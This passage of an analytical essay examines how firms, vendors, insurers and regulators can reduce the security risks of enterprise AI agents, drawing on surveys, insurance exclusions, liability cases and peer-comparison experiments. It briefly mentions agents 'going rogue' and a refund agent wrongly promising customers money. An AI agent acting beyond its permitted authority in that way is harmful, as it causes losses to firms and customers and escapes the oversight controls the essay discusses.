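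*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes similar advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives. AWS compares an agent's early stages to a new employee's probation. One of the firms, the Brazilian bank Bradesco, classifies each AI project by whether it uses personal data, whether it runs live and whether a person must stay involved, and has a set of controls for each combination.

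A firm can also reduce what an agent is allowed to do. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or drop some of their agents because of governance failures, according to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*. Removing an agent's payment access, for example, also removes the security gaps that came with it, which can be quicker than closing them one by one.

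The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data is harder to comply with. Read strictly, it rules out even the drafting stage, because customers' emails contain personal data. Many companies already use agents beyond these limits, so the advice will probably affect how they deploy agents more than whether they do.

### Defaults that force a choice

A platform can remove a gap from every new agent at once, much as Amazon blocked public access to new storage buckets. In the retailer example, reducing the number of gaps per agent helped more than repairing gaps faster.

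The six agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. A platform could also start every agent with read-only access and full logs. The customer has to decide who owns the shop's agent and how large a refund needs approval, but the platform could refuse to start the agent until the customer has done so. California's password rule similarly lets makers of connected devices require customers to set a password before first use. The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends a similar rule inside companies, where no agent would go live unless it is registered, has an owner, and can be monitored and stopped.

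Some customers would give careless answers, such as "IT department" and a limit of £1 million, but at least somebody would have seen the questions. The bigger obstacle is that with each question at set-up, a vendor may lose customers to a competitor that asks none.

### What buyers can demand

Customers could give vendors a reason to ask those questions. In Okta's survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 98% said they would consider agent controls when renewing software contracts, but only 17% called the controls a significant requirement. Another 59% said the controls would have a strong positive influence, though a vendor without them could still keep the contract. These answers describe intentions, and Okta has an interest in the results because it promotes a connection standard that it wants vendors to adopt.

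Demands work best when the buyer can check the result. The shop can ask a vendor to show it a month of an agent's logs, or to cut off one agent while the others keep running. A promise that the product is secure is much harder to check, and even outside assessors certified Heartland before its breach.

A shop with 400 employees can't negotiate much with Microsoft, but it can benefit when a bank with 100,000 negotiates, because vendors often sell small customers the features they built for large ones, though perhaps at an extra price. Contracts can also make suppliers pay for breaches they cause, but software contracts commonly cap this at about a year's fees, far less than a large breach costs.

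### Insurance can reduce the debt or add to it

Cyber insurance covers part of the cost of a breach, so it lowers the interest a firm pays on its security debt. The effect on the debt depends on how insurers set premiums. The retailer with 180 gaps expects to lose $36,000 a month. If an insurer charges it a flat $36,000 a month, closing a gap saves the insurer $200 a month and the retailer nothing, so the retailer has no incentive to close any, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the premium instead falls by $200 for each gap closed, the retailer has the same incentive as an uninsured firm, and it sees the cost every month rather than once in several years.

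To price this way, insurers have to see the gaps. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* cites the analytics company CyberCube as saying that insurers are watching whether agents have only the access they need, whether anything checks high-impact actions beforehand, and whether the firm can see what its agents do. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb tells buyers to document who owns their AI before they renew. Together these cover four of the refund agent's seven controls.

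So far, insurers seem to be excluding AI risks faster than they are pricing them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard generative AI exclusions from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. As of July 2026, it wasn't clear how many insurers would use them.

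The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. According to *The AI Coverage Gap*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, such exclusions extend to statements by chatbots and virtual agents. If the refund agent wrongly promised a customer money, such a policy might not pay.

When an insurer excludes AI losses, the firm bears them in full, which should make it more careful, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who thinks most companies that have lost AI cover don't know it. Kenneally's company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if insurers think they need that evidence. Still, policies are hard to interpret. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, read insurers' filings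 and found that most insurers don't state a position on AI losses. According to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), insurers are still debating whether an autonomous agent fits their definition of an attacker. Even a policy that covers AI may pay little. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays $500,000 on an AI claim.

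*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of firms that can insure against AI losses. A small language model made the decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 days. To estimate the losses, the researchers ran a real agent on 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated environment. In three runs with insurance, 84.4% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75.0% in three runs without it. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without.

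That is about 13% more firms using AI. If each firm had as many security gaps as before, the total debt would also be about 13% larger. Insured firms might close more gaps to get cheaper cover, or fewer because the insurer would pay for losses. Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so their simulation can't show which, but it is evidence that insurance would speed up adoption, at least among simulated firms.

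### Liability and regulators

The retailer in the earlier example leaves its gaps open for up to 15 months, instead of 7.5, when customers bear half the resulting losses. If customers could recover all their losses from the retailer, the limit would return to 7.5 months. If they could recover only a fifth, it would be 12.5 months.

A company usually can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The award was only about C$800, but the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

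Data protection law is a bigger threat to a British shop. Since May 2018 it has required companies to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to report serious breaches within 72 hours. It makes no exception for agents, and fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 the regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over the theft of 6.6 million people's data in 2023. One of Capita's failings was a lack of least privilege, because it set weak limits on what administrators' accounts could do.

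Newer European rules affect the shop less. The EU's AI Act requires firms that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring, to assign trained people to oversee it and to keep its logs for at least six months, but refunds probably don't count as high-risk. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so individuals can claim compensation from its maker for injury, damaged property or destroyed data. This gives vendors another reason to choose safe defaults, but the shop can't claim, because the rules don't cover businesses' losses.

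Regulators can sometimes change behaviour without fines. *Disciplining Digital Risk* examines the European Central Bank's 2024 test of how well banks would withstand a cyberattack. The test did not affect how much capital banks had to hold, and each bank's results stayed private. Banks that had invested too little for their level of risk then raised their cybersecurity investment by 34% relative to the others. The effect was mainly among banks that supervisors already watched most closely, so close supervision, which an online shop doesn't have, seems to have mattered more than the test itself.

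Telling investors about security seems to do less. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026) studied US rules from 2023 that require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk. Companies now disclose more, but markets have been indifferent, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*.

### Publishing how many peers use a control

If firms copy what they can see, making security controls visible could spread those too. Researchers have tested peer comparison on ordinary security, though apparently not on agents. Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, studied 1,262 firms in Asia. In 2017 they emailed a random half of them three times, telling each firm how much spam was leaving its network, how many phishing sites were on its servers, and how it ranked among its peers. They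 also published the results on a website. Outgoing spam is a useful measure because it often means somebody has hijacked a firm's machines.

On one measure, spam fell by roughly 13% relative to firms that received no emails, and by about 35% among firms that already had a problem. Across the whole sample, another spam measure showed no clear change, and neither did phishing sites. Web hosting companies may have been reluctant to remove those sites because the phishers were paying customers. The third email had no clear effect, possibly because firms had lost interest.

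*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar experiment on 7,919 American organisations. The researchers showed some organisations their results privately and published the results of others. Publication significantly reduced spam from the organisations that had been sending the most.

These experiments ranked firms by something outsiders can count. Firms' controls on their agents are mostly hidden, so ranking firms by those controls would require audits or honest self-reporting. The experiments also can't show how much of the improvement came from the comparison with peers, because firms received a warning about their own problems along with the ranking.

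Publishing the share of firms that use a control could backfire. In EMA's survey, only 33% of firms limited agents to the access they needed. A firm that thought nearly everyone did so might relax on learning the real figure. News about rivals' robots worked in Italy because firms had underestimated how many rivals used them, but nobody knows whether firms underestimate or overestimate the use of controls. It would be safer to publish what the best-run firms in an industry do, or to tell each firm its own rank.

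### The case against slowing down

Delaying an agent costs money even when it makes the agent safer, and it reduces risk only if someone uses the time to add controls. If the retailer's agent waits two months in a queue and then gets a ten-minute review, the delay costs $6,000 and the agent is as dangerous as it was before.

Strict review also leads employees to hide their agents. Some firms in the AWS interviews still applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. Markovic reports that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

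Whether strict review is worthwhile depends on how many teams hide their agents to avoid it. Suppose ten teams would each launch an agent with four gaps if nobody reviewed them, or 40 gaps in total. Strict review cuts this to one gap per agent, but a hidden agent lacks all seven controls. If two teams hide their agents, there are 22 gaps. If five do, there are 40 again, and the security team doesn't know about 35 of them. A quick review that leaves two gaps per agent would leave 20 in total if no team hid from it, which is fewer than strict review leaves when two or more teams hide.

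IBM's survey of technology executives seems to show that firms can have both speed and control. IBM reports that organisations with built-in controls ran 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual checks and had 25% fewer incidents. That works out to about 95% fewer incidents per agent if the 25% refers to total incidents, but 12 times as many in total if it refers to incidents per agent.

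Neither reading shows that built-in controls caused the difference. A firm with good engineers and a large technology budget can build controls into its systems and run many agents safely, but it might have had few incidents with manual checks too. Firms may also have automated their controls because they had so many agents. The agents could differ as well, since a firm with thousands of them probably uses many for small tasks that can't do much harm.

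IBM's definition of an incident may also favour automation, because it counts unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Organisations reported an average of 54 in a year. A firm where a clerk reads every refund before it goes out will correct more mistakes by hand than one where software blocks some and nobody notices the rest. The first firm would therefore report more incidents even if its customers suffered less harm. The comparison is also between two kinds of control, so it does not support launching agents without any.

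A large company could test this by giving built-in controls to a random half of its teams this year and to the other half next year, then comparing how quickly each group launches agents and how much money and data its agents lose. If the first group launches sooner and loses less, security staff would have a much stronger argument than any survey has given them for building the controls before the agents.
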